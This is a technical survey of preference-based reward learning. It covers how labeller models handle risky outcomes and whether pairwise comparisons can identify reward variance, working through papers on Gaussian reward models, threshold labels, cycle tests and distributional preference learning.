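A labeller watching a clip of a robot crossing rough ground sees how that crossing went, but not the odds. Suppose the safe route gives a reward of 0 and the risky route gives either 10 or a loss, with equal chances. A consistent labeller who judges by reward will rank a win above the safe route and the safe route above a loss. If the loss is 1, the risky route averages 4.5 and the robot should take it. If the loss is 1,000, the risky route averages −495 and the robot should take the safe one. The labels are the same in both cases, however many pairs the labeller compares. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* uses a similar gamble, with a fixed loss of 10 and a win of either 9 or 11, to prove that noiseless labels based on summed reward cannot always identify the best policy.

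Some label noise helps, because how often the labeller prefers the worse option indicates how much worse it is. A logistic labeller with $\beta = 1$ prefers a loss of 1 to the safe route about 27% of the time, a loss of 10 about once in 22,000 times, and a loss of 1,000 effectively never. Noisy labels can therefore distinguish small losses from one another, but not the largest losses, which matter most.

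The same paper includes a test of this problem in a simulated delivery task. On a five-by-five grid, each move costs 1 and an episode ends in a safe cell, which pays 50, or in a risk cell, which pays a high or a low amount with probability one half. Every grid has one safe cell and one, two or seven risk cells. The researchers generated 3,000 pairs of three-move segments for each grid and labelled them either by summed reward or by regret. The regret of a move is the expected reward it gives up compared with the best available move:

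$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the expected reward from acting optimally from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In each case the learner correctly assumed which kind of labeller had produced its data. The table gives the number of grids, out of ten for each pair of payoffs, on which the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour.

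| Risk cell pays | Average | Summed reward, no noise | Summed reward, with noise | Regret, with or without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 475 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | −450 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these conditions are easy for reasons unrelated to risk. With payoffs of 1 or −50, even a risk cell that pays 1 is worse than the safe cell, so every relevant label correctly marks the safe cell as better. With payoffs of 100 or −1, a risk cell is worth 49.5 on average and the safe cell is worth 50, so an agent does about equally well in either.

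The other two conditions are the real test, because the agent should seek out risk cells when their possible rewards are 1,000 and −50 and avoid them when they are 100 and −1,000. A labeller who sums rewards ranks every possible pair of segments the same way in both conditions. Adding noise barely changes this. Segments that end differently have rewards at least 47 apart, so the chance that noise reverses a given comparison between them is below $10^{-20}$. The learner therefore can't tell the two conditions apart from the labels, and any reward it learns can be right for at most one of them. With noisy labels, it succeeded on all ten grids when the loss was 1,000 and on none when the win was 1,000, as we'd expect if it had learned to avoid risk cells in both conditions. Its success shouldn't count as evidence that it inferred the size of the loss from the noise.

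Without noise, the learner failed in both conditions, though the argument doesn't require this. It may have learned similar values for the two kinds of cell and headed for whichever was nearer, which would be far from optimal in either condition.

Regret labels succeed in every case because they depend on the quality of the move, regardless of luck. In the earlier example with a loss of 1, the risky move has a regret of 0 and the safe move a regret of 4.5, so the labeller favours the risky move even after watching it fail. But this labeller has to know the odds and payoffs beforehand, and the simulation calculates its regrets from the true reward. Its labels also contain no outcome risk, since a lucky and an unlucky crossing tie, so a reward model can't learn the spread of payoffs from them. Labels based on summed reward do contain that spread, but they lose the size of any large loss.

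### Labellers who know the odds

A third option is to have the labeller compare whole gambles. Tung, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), using a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. The robot has seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each scene and action, the team ran the simulation 50 times and recorded five features of each run: clearance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness and collisions. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights of 0.10, −0.20, 0.30, 0.05 and −0.25.

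The labeller assigns each action a value $V$ based on all 50 runs and prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability $\sigma(\beta[V(A)-V(B)])$. One type of labeller uses expected utility, which means that $V$ is simply the average reward. The other follows cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people depart from averages when they face risk. It makes losses count for more than gains and exaggerates small probabilities. The labeller measures each reward from a reference point that separates gains from losses. A gain of size $g$ then has a subjective value of $g^{\alpha}$, and a loss of size $l$ has a subjective value of $-\lambda\, l^{\eta}$. The labeller also replaces a probability $p$ with the weight

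$$w(p) = \exp\big(-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}\big).$$

The symbol $\gamma$ now controls how strongly the labeller distorts probabilities. Tung and colleagues used two profiles, which also differ in a fifth parameter, $\delta$. The first uses values from Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists who developed the theory, including a loss multiplier $\lambda$ of 2.25. The second is stronger, with a loss multiplier of 3 and probability parameters of 0.5.

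Suppose one run in 50 ends in a loss of 1 and the rest yield 0, with 0 as the reference point. The expected utility of this gamble is −0.02. The stronger prospect-theory labeller gives the 2% chance a weight of 0.14 and multiplies the loss by 3, so it values the gamble at about −0.41, roughly twenty times worse for the same true reward and odds.

Tung and colleagues then trained two learners on labels from each type of labeller. One assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the reward weights and the prospect-theory parameters together. They scored both by action regret on new scenes. Action regret is the value the labeller would lose by accepting the learner's choice of action, whereas regret in the delivery task was a property of a move. Across five random seeds, the expected-utility learner had the lowest regret when the labeller used expected utility. For both prospect-theory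 labellers, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as data grew, and the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher.

The result points the same way as an experiment in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, where learners on 100 random grids without outcome risk did best on labels from the rule they assumed. But the scoring makes part of the result unavoidable. Action regret measures value as the labeller perceives it, including any distortions, so a learner that recovered the five reward weights perfectly and averaged over outcomes would still lose points whenever a distortion changed the labeller's choice. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner distorts the reward to explain cautious choices. This is plausible, but action regret alone can't show it. Comparing the learned weights with the true ones would test it more directly.

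Another drawback of expected-utility labels is that a reward model can't learn outcome risk from them, which matters when testing reward variance. Two actions with the same average reward get a preference probability of 0.5, whether both have certain outcomes or one is very risky. Prospect-theory labels do depend on the spread of outcomes, but the spread raises or lowers the preference for the action, which an ordinary reward model would represent as a difference in reward.

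Knowing the odds makes it possible to infer the size of a loss from people's choices. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses a decision-maker who faces a series of yes-or-no choices, such as whether to quarantine a traveller who may be ill. If a test shows whether the traveller is ill, everyone makes the same choice, so an observer learns nothing about their priorities. If the traveller has symptoms but no test result, the choice depends on how bad the person thinks each mistake would be. The best rule is to quarantine once the probability of illness passes a threshold $c$, where $c$ is the loss from quarantining a healthy person and $1-c$ is the loss from releasing a sick one. An observer who finds the threshold can therefore tell how the person weighs the two mistakes.

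The same reasoning applies to the gamble that pays 10 or a loss. If the chance of losing is $q$ and the loss is $L$, a labeller who maximises the average payoff takes the risk when

$$q < \frac{10}{10+L}.$$

The threshold is 0.91 for a loss of 1 and about 0.01 for a loss of 1,000. An observer could easily tell these cases apart by watching which risks the labeller accepts, but never by comparing finished crossings.

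Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate the threshold to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $\delta$ is now the chance of failure and $p_c$ measures how often the observed cases fall near the threshold. If the chances of losing are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 74 decisions are enough for a precision of 0.05 with 95% confidence. Telling a loss of 1,000 from a loss of 500 takes about 760, because those thresholds are only 0.01 apart. If no case is uncertain, no number of decisions is enough.

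These guarantees require that the choices are binary and do not form a sequence, that the observer knows how likely each outcome is given what the decision-maker saw, and that the decision-maker minimises expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell relax the last condition for people who ignore some of the evidence, but this takes more data if the observer doesn't know which evidence they ignore. They leave prospect theory to future work, which matters here because someone who exaggerates small chances will refuse a gamble at a lower risk and so appear to fear a larger loss. A testbed would also need to vary the risk, because a single level can only show which side of the threshold a labeller is on. The gridworld's risky region always replaces an action with probability 0.1.

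### Do people follow any of these rules?

The most direct evidence comes from the human study in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. The researchers taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game with rewards in dollars, then asked each worker to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. Removing people who seemed not to understand the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers measured how well each rule predicted these preferences by its loss on held-out data, where lower is better and guessing 0.5 every time gives 0.69. The summed-reward rule had a loss of 0.62, and the regret rule had a loss of 0.57.

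So regret describes these people better, but neither rule describes them well. A model that always gave the chosen segment a probability of 0.57 would have about the same loss as regret, although some of regret's loss comes from answers of "same", each of which has a loss of at least 0.69. A more flexible formula, with separate weights for the starting position, the rewards along the way and the final position, reduced the loss to 0.55. Its fitted weights suggest that people considered how good the starting position was, but only about half as much as they would under the regret rule.

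Adding a constant chance of a random answer did not improve any of the rules. This is some evidence against the mistaken labeller and the similar assumption in Christiano and colleagues' model. But removing inattentive workers may have removed most of the random answers.

The delivery game had no random outcomes, so these answers can't show whether people judge a gamble by its odds or by how it turned out. The researchers suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. Tung and colleagues cite behavioural research for loss aversion and the overweighting of rare disasters, but they have not yet tested their labellers against people judging robots. It is also unclear how a person would take in 50 simulated runs of each action. Laidlaw and Russell warn of a description–experience gap, in which people respond differently to an option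 described in the abstract than to one they experience.

The remaining rules have less support. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each of their labellers alone may not match real behaviour, and they suggest combining several faults in one labeller. Xu and colleagues offer no human data for the 0.6 or for the threshold of 10. A person might well prefer a shorter route 60% of the time, but it's hard to imagine anyone preferring the run that spent longer on dangerous ground when two runs were equally good.

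## Can pairwise choices reveal the variance of a reward at all?

Every labelling rule so far comes down to a preference probability for each pair, and a reward model that outputs a variance has to work backwards from labels drawn with those probabilities. The usual choice is the Gaussian reward model, a version of a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. It assumes that the value a labeller sees in option $A$ varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $m_A$ and standard deviation $s_A$. The labeller draws a value for each option and picks the larger. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, so

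$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a normal draw with mean 0 and deviation 1 falls below $z$. The Bradley–Terry model gives every option noise of the same size, whereas this formula lets each option have its own. The extra freedom creates a problem, which shows up with a single pair:

| Gap in means | Deviation of A | Deviation of B | Chance that A wins |
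|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.76 |

The fraction inside $\Phi$ is 0.71 in every row, so the probability is always 0.76. The first two rows differ only in their units. A and B are equally uncertain in the first row, but B is seven times as uncertain as A in the last. A million labels on this pair would estimate the probability very precisely but would not help in choosing between the rows.

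### More options give more equations

Fang and colleagues prove that adding the same number to every mean in the Gaussian model, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. Two reward models trained on the same labels can therefore have standard deviations that differ by a factor of ten and fit equally well. A standard deviation of 0.08 can be interpreted only if something other than the comparisons fixes the scale.

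That result covers the first two rows of the table but not the third, where only the ratio between the deviations changes. Whether labels can determine such ratios depends on how many options the labellers compare. With $n$ options there are $n$ means and $n$ deviations, but the two harmless changes make two of these numbers arbitrary, leaving $2n-2$ unknowns. Each pair gives one equation, so there are $n(n-1)/2$ equations. Two options give one equation for two unknowns, three options give three equations for four unknowns, and four options give six equations for six unknowns. Labellers therefore have to compare at least four options with one another before all the relative variances can be recovered.

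Suppose three options, A, B and C, have mean rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, 2 and 1. B beats A with probability 0.67, C beats B with probability 0.67, and C beats A with probability 0.92. Means of 0, 0.90 and 2 with standard deviations of 0.2, 2.01 and 1.4 produce the same three probabilities. The labels show that B is the noisiest option. If we fix the scale so that the variances of A and C add up to 2, B's variance must lie between 4 and 4.05. But the labels don't show how much of that total comes from A and how much from C.

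A fourth option, D, can help with that. Suppose D has a mean of 3 and a deviation of 1. The second set of values can match five of the six probabilities if D instead has a mean of 3.53 and a deviation of 1.65, but it then predicts that D beats B 84% of the time, instead of the true 81%. Telling these rates apart takes several hundred labels on that pair. So even when relative variances are recoverable in principle, most datasets may have too few labels per pair to recover them.

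Even having enough equations doesn't guarantee a solution. If all the means are equal, every preference probability is 0.5 whatever the variances are, so the equations can't determine the variances. The risky gridworld comes close to this case. If coin tosses decide the pairs that its 0.6 rule doesn't cover, all safe segments must have one mean and all risky segments another. The labels then determine only the gap between the two means divided by the square root of the summed variances, which is 0.25. A gap of 0.36 fits equally well with standard deviations of 1 for both, 0.2 for safe and 1.4 for risky, or 1.4 for safe and 0.2 for risky. Even with thousands of distinct segments, these labels would give a Gaussian reward model no basis for assigning more uncertainty to the risky route. This doesn't refute Xu and colleagues' maps, since their method doesn't infer standard deviations from the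 preference probabilities.

### The scale can differ from prompt to prompt

Language-model datasets make the problem worse, because labellers compare only responses to the same prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* gives each prompt its own noise scale. Multiplying that scale and the prompt's rewards by the same factor changes no probability, and the factor can be different for every prompt. The same holds for the Gaussian model whenever both options in a comparison share a prompt, so the ambiguity is larger than the single common factor in Fang and colleagues' proposition. If a reward model's deviations are twice as large on medical questions as on cooking questions, comparisons within prompts can't show whether that ratio is correct.

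In practice, a neural network shares its parameters across prompts, which discourages arbitrary factors. The network's architecture and training then determine what the data do not, so another network could give a different result.

Few prompts have enough responses for the number of equations to match the number of unknowns. The same paper audits its training data from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections of human comparisons between language-model responses. Only one pair of responses is available for 6,764 of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 and 22,112 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3.

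One way to determine the scale is to add a quantity known in units of reward. HelpSteer's annotators also report how strongly they prefer the better response, and the paper turns each level of strength into a margin, which it subtracts from the reward gap before dividing by the noise scale. Suppose the gap is 4 and the scale is 2. A margin of 1 gives a score of 1.5, and a margin of 3 gives a score of 0.5. Someone who knows only the margins and the scores can recover the scale by dividing the difference in margins, 2, by the difference in scores, 1.

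The paper proves that this works exactly when the margins cannot be rewritten as a fixed bonus for each response. Excluding pairs of a response with itself, none of the HelpSteer2 prompts and 12 of the HelpSteer3 prompts meet that condition. The theorem also assumes the scores are known, but real annotators supply only choices and preference strengths. The paper therefore fits one scale function shared across all prompts and does not claim that this function recovers the true annotation noise.

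### When rewards move together

The Gaussian formula assumes the two draws are independent, but hidden context can easily break that assumption. A labeller in a hurry values every short route more than usual, so the rewards of two short routes rise and fall together, and the variance of their difference is smaller than the sum of their variances.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise choices cannot identify a Gaussian model with correlations. For three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce the same pairwise choice probabilities. Adding options doesn't help. Correlations give each pair its own spread, so each new pair adds an unknown as well as an equation, and the gaps between means are further unknowns. With $n$ options, there are always $n-2$ more unknowns than equations.

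They also prove that asking for the best of three options does identify the means and covariances, up to changes that affect no choice, such as a common shift or a change of scale. Suppose three independent options have equal means and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 3. In pairs, each wins half the time. In a choice among all three, the noisy option wins 43% of the time and the others 29% each, because its wider spread more often produces a value high enough to beat both rivals. An experimenter who controls a simulated labeller could collect three-way choices as easily as pairwise ones, though their usefulness depends on the labeller drawing one value per option and using it for the whole choice.

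### Two threshold labels per option

Fang and colleagues keep the pairwise comparisons and add two yes-or-no labels for single responses, which they call anchors. Each label records whether the response's value on that occasion reached a threshold, with a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If a response has mean $m$ and deviation $s$, the chance that it reaches threshold $k$ is

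$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{m-\tau_k}{s}\right).$$

Let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, the number that $\Phi$ turns into $q_k$. Then $m - \tau_1 = s z_1$ and $m - \tau_2 = s z_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the mean, which leaves

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad m = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

With thresholds of 0 and 2, a response that reaches the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 16% of the time has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. With shares of 69% and 31%, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2. A single threshold would give one equation for these two unknowns. The distance between the thresholds fixes the unit of reward, so the labels are reliable only to the extent that the thresholds are stable. If annotators demand more of a medical answer than of a recipe before calling it good, the scale again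 differs by prompt.

In theory, these labels are enough to identify both functions, because the solution doesn't use the comparisons. The comparisons add data on the gaps between responses. Fang and colleagues prove that, for smooth enough reward and deviation functions, the errors in both shrink to zero as the two datasets grow, at a rate that depends on the size of the smaller one.

They test the method in a simulation where the truth is known. A prompt $x$ and a response $y$ are each a list of ten numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The true mean reward is

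$$m^*(x,y) = 2\left(x^\top W y + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\tanh\frac{x^\top a_k}{\sqrt{10}}\,\tanh\frac{y^\top b_k}{\sqrt{10}}\right),$$

and the true deviation is

$$s^*(x,y) = 0.01 + \frac{2.99}{3}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{x^\top v_1}{\sqrt{10}}\right)+\sigma\!\left(\frac{y^\top v_2}{\sqrt{10}}\right)+\sigma\!\left(\frac{(x\odot y)^\top v_3}{\sqrt{10}}\right)\right].$$

Here $W$, $a_k$, $b_k$ and $v_k$ are fixed random parameters, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $x \odot y$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The deviation ranges from 0.01 to 3 and averages about 1.5. The Gaussian formula turns these values into a preference probability for each pair, and a soft label records the share of several simulated votes. The appendix gives the number of votes as five in one place and ten in another.

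Fang and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples, with 2,000 more for validation and 2,000 for testing. They compared a Bradley–Terry model, a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone, and a Gaussian model with threshold labels. All three used the same network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. The model with threshold labels predicted preferences best and came closest to the true means and deviations. It improved as the share of available threshold labels rose from 10% to 100%. When the team corrupted up to 40% of those labels, it got worse but still outperformed the Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone.

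"Closest" means the highest correlation between estimated and true values. Correlation is an odd choice because it is unaffected by a common shift or change of scale, the two ambiguities the threshold labels are meant to remove. A model whose deviations were all three times too large would still have a correlation of 1. The simulation results include no error in units of reward, so they don't directly test whether the thresholds fixed the scale.

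The baseline's lower score must have another cause, possibly limited data or the prompt-specific scale. One of the three terms in the true deviation depends only on the prompt, and comparisons within a prompt do not determine that term. If the scale is the cause, the problem solved with threshold labels was harder than the one in the proposition.

Correlation would also hide much of the error caused by bad threshold labels. Each label falls into one of three categories: below both thresholds, between them, or above both. If 40% of the labels for the response with a mean of 1 and a deviation of 1 are moved to one of the other two categories, the formula gives a deviation of 1.58 from the threshold labels alone. An error measured in reward units would show this inflation, but a correlation might barely change if other responses' deviations rose too.

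The test is also easier for the method in other ways. The labels come from the same Gaussian model that the network fits, and the threshold labels come from the true distribution of each response's value. The test shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. Real preference datasets rarely include threshold labels, so for those datasets Fang and colleagues have to construct them from other models' scores.

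### Does the randomness belong to the label or the reward?

Using threshold labels to measure a reward's variance assumes that the reward varies. *RewardUQ* keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption that the reward is fixed and the labels are random. Under that assumption, if a reward model still predicts a large variance after a million labels on every pair, the variance is an error. For a Gaussian reward model, the same variance could be correct.

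*RewardUQ* also describes a mixed version, which Lou and colleagues use. Both rewards are drawn at random, and the labeller then chooses between them with ordinary Bradley–Terry noise. Averaging over the draws flattens the logistic curve. A gap of 2 between the mean rewards gives a preference probability of 0.88 with no reward noise, about 0.82 if both rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.67 if both have a standard deviation of 3. For a single pair, a smaller gap with no reward noise would explain either of the lower probabilities equally well.

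A dataset of comparisons can only determine how often each option beats each other option, whatever the labeller's mental process. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts its analysis from these probabilities. Suppose one simulated labeller draws random rewards and another keeps the rewards fixed but makes random mistakes. If their preference probabilities match on every pair, no reward model can distinguish their labels, even though the experimenter knows which program produced them.

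Some choice probabilities rule out a fixed reward with ordinary noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of C over A must equal the log-odds of C over B plus those of B over A. In the earlier example with the noisy option B, both of these are 0.72, so C should beat A with log-odds of 1.44, or 81% of the time. The true figure is 92%. More generally, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that a fixed scalar reward can match the data exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of options. In this example, the sum differs from zero by about 1.0. It would still differ by 0.15 if all three options had a standard deviation of 1, because Gaussian noise isn't quite logistic, so a small departure from zero is weak evidence of unequal variances.

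When the test fails, developers can still fit a Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit is the closest set of consistent probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the example, the gap between A and C will be near 1.44 if most comparisons involve B, and near 2.46 if most are between A and C. So if a reward seems to change with the choice of pairs, the variances may be unequal.

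Pukdee and colleagues also identify a design that makes the test useless. If the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate distributions, a Bradley–Terry model can always represent the preferences. A fixed reward therefore can't fail if the experimenter generates good responses with one program and bad responses with another, and labels the good ones as winners.

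Xing applies the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty. A single fixed score per model therefore does not fit these votes, although the misfit is tiny, at 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes also pool many prompts and voters, which could produce the inconsistency even if no one person's judgement is random. Counting ties as half a win for each side raised the p-value to 0.06.

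Rejecting the fixed reward doesn't establish the Gaussian alternative. Xing proposes that the rewards are fixed but labellers attend more closely to some comparisons than to others. The log-odds for a pair are $\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the true reward gap and $\beta$ is the attention the labeller gives that pair. (Xing also allows a default tendency to pick one side.) The labels determine only the product, so they can't distinguish a pair that is close to 50–50 because the options are equally good from one that is close because the difference is hard to see.

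In his example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A beats both B and C with log-odds of 0.4, or 60% of the time, while B beats C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. The option with the higher true reward wins most of the time in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks B above A because B beats C by such a large margin.

No Gaussian reward model can match those three probabilities, even if its rewards are correlated. If we measure each lead in standard deviations of that pair's reward difference, A would need almost the same modest lead over B as over C, while B would need a lead over C nearly five times as large. The three standard deviations can't differ by enough to allow that. So a testbed can show that a Gaussian model is wrong if it compares at least three options and has enough labels to estimate each probability well. It can't distinguish between explanations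 that predict the same probabilities.

For those, the experimenter needs some observation other than a single choice, and response times are one possibility. Xing reanalyses a task in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements of which of two bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The angle judgements had a correct answer, so response times may be less informative about preferences between texts.

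Repeated choices by the same labeller provide more direct evidence on the dispute. If three options have equal means and standard deviations, the chance that a labeller prefers A to both B and C is 1/3 when the labeller draws one value for each option and keeps it, but 1/4 when fresh noise enters at every comparison. Each pair splits 50–50 in both cases, so the difference is lost if the dataset doesn't record who gave each label.

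## Can a reward model detect disagreement whose cause it cannot see?

When a dataset doesn't record who gave each label, a reward model has to infer disagreement from the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning for this case. Their models output a range of possible utilities for each option, which should be wide wherever hidden context affects the labels. They first tried the method on their synthetic test with the hidden coin.

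### A coin that the model cannot see

In that test, an option $a$ below 0.8 is always worth $a$, while an option from 0.8 up is worth $2a$ on heads and nothing on tails. Every option is therefore worth $a$ on average, so the best choice on average is 1. But a label shows only which option was worth more on that toss. An option below 0.8 beats every smaller option, and on tails it also beats the options from 0.8 up, which make up a fifth of the total. Its average chance of beating a random rival is therefore $a + 0.1$. An option from 0.8 up beats everything below 0.8 on heads and loses to nearly all of it on tails. Against another option from 0.8 up, it wins on heads if it is larger and ties on tails. If a tie counts as half a win, its average chance of winning is $a/2 + 0.05$.

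| Option | Average utility | True standard deviation | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The chance of winning drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at the threshold, although the average utility doesn't drop. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model follows the chance of winning closely. An agent trained on its scores would choose an option just under 0.8 instead of the better ones above it.

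### Ordinary reward models count wins

They prove that this happens in general. The average chance of winning against the other options is known as the Borda count, after an 18th-century voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Their theorem states that a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count. The reason is that the loss is lowest when, for every option $a$,

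$$\sum_{c \ne a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \ne a} P(a \succ c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ when $a$ is compared once with each rival, and the right side is the number $a$ gets on average. Raising an option's reward raises its predicted wins, so an option that wins more must have a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps the rewards finite and leaves the ranking unchanged.

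The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each option any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real training departs from these assumptions, because comparisons are sparse and one network has to handle many prompts and responses. In the coin test, the ranking depends heavily on which pairs are compared. Option 0.9 splits its comparisons 50–50 with every option below 0.8, so a Bradley–Terry model places it in the middle of whichever of those options it is compared with. If the experimenter compared it only with options below 0.2, it would rank near option 0.1.

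Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks options by average utility if the hidden context adds independent noise from the same distribution to every option, such as normal noise of a fixed size. The coin breaks this condition because it affects only the top fifth of the options. Borda count can also misrank options even when, in every pair, most people prefer the one with the higher average utility. In one of their examples of this, option A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, option B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and option C is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, but B has the highest Borda count because 90% of people prefer it to C, while only 60% prefer A to C.

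Compromises can lose in the same way. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case with three queries that the model cannot tell apart and three strategies for answering them. One strategy has the highest total utility but is not the best on any query. It loses the Borda count with a total of 3 to the winner's 4.

### The same labels, a different average

A better loss function wouldn't solve this problem, because even unlimited comparisons can't always recover the ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two cases. In both, one option has a utility of 0. The other's utility is equally likely to be 3 or −1 in the first case, and 1 or −3 in the second. The labels split 50–50 both times, but the other option's average utility falls from 1 to −1.

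Their own test has the same problem. If the options from 0.8 up had a utility of $a$ on heads instead of $2a$, every label would stay the same, because a utility of 0.8 or more still beats everything below 0.8, and the larger of two high options still wins on heads. But the average utility of those options would fall to between 0.4 and 0.5, so they would go from being the best options to being worse than anything between 0.5 and 0.8. The ordinary model's ranking would be badly wrong in the published version and nearly right in this one.

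The true standard deviation also halves, from $a$ to $a/2$. So although the test has a known variance, a model can't infer its value from the labels. The labels do show that the options from 0.8 up behave differently from the rest.

### Two models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two kinds of distribution. The mean-and-variance model is the Gaussian reward model, trained on comparisons alone. The categorical model fixes a set of evenly spaced utility values and learns how likely each option is to take each value. To predict a comparison, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the first option has the higher value, plus half the probability of a tie:

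$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i,j} p_i(A)\,p_j(B)\,\times \begin{cases} 1 & u_i > u_j\\ \tfrac12 & u_i = u_j\\ 0 & u_i < u_j. \end{cases}$$

They report that the method gives wide distributions above 0.8, where the coin matters. They show this in plots but give no score for how close the learned deviations are to the true ones. As a test of ordering, the result is a clear success that an ordinary reward model cannot match.

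A reward model that fits these preferences may not learn deviations of the correct size. Options 0.5 and 0.9 each win half of their comparisons with each other, but a Gaussian model with the correct means and deviations would predict that option 0.5 wins only 33% of the time. For the model to predict 50% against every option below 0.8, the deviation for option 0.9 must be far larger than the whole range of means below it. The loss keeps improving as that deviation grows, so its final size depends on the network and on when training stops.

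The categorical model can fit these pairs exactly. It gives each high option a 50% chance of the top value and a 50% chance of the bottom one, with the other options in between. This matches the shape of the true utility, which is either very high or zero. But the loss depends only on the order of the values, and their even spacing is an assumption. On a scale from 0 to 1, the high options would have a mean and standard deviation of about 0.5 whether heads gave $a$, $2a$ or $20a$.

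Both models also assume independent draws, but the paper defines the data so that one coin toss applies to both options in a comparison. The larger of two high options wins 75% of the time with a shared coin, but would win 62.5% of the time if each option had its own. This conflict has little influence here because only 4% of random pairs contain two high options. It would not necessarily show up as a poor fit, because a categorical model with enough values can reach 75% with independent draws by making the larger option slightly better on tails too, when both are actually worth nothing.

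In other cases, the assumption could hide the disagreement completely. Suppose half the labellers in one population value the short route at 1 and the long route at 0, and the other half do the reverse. In a second population, half value both routes at 1 and half value both at 0. Each route has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both populations, and the labels split 50–50 in both if ties count as half a win. But the first population is divided over which route the robot should take, while nobody in the second has a preference. Separate distributions for each option cannot represent this difference.

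### How much of the variation does the model explain?

To summarise the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use a version of the $r^2$ statistic from regression. If the model gives option $a$ a mean $\hat m(a)$ and a standard deviation $\hat s(a)$, then

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat m(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat m(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat s(a)^2]}.$$

An $r^2$ of 1 means that the option alone determines its utility. Lower values mean that more of the variation comes from something missing from the model's input. In the coin test the true value is 0.34, because the coin accounts for about two-thirds of the variance even though it affects only a fifth of the options. If heads gave a utility of $a$ instead of $2a$, the true value would be 0.52, but the labels would be exactly the same. So $r^2$ can't be an absolute measure of hidden context, though it might still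 be useful for comparing datasets.

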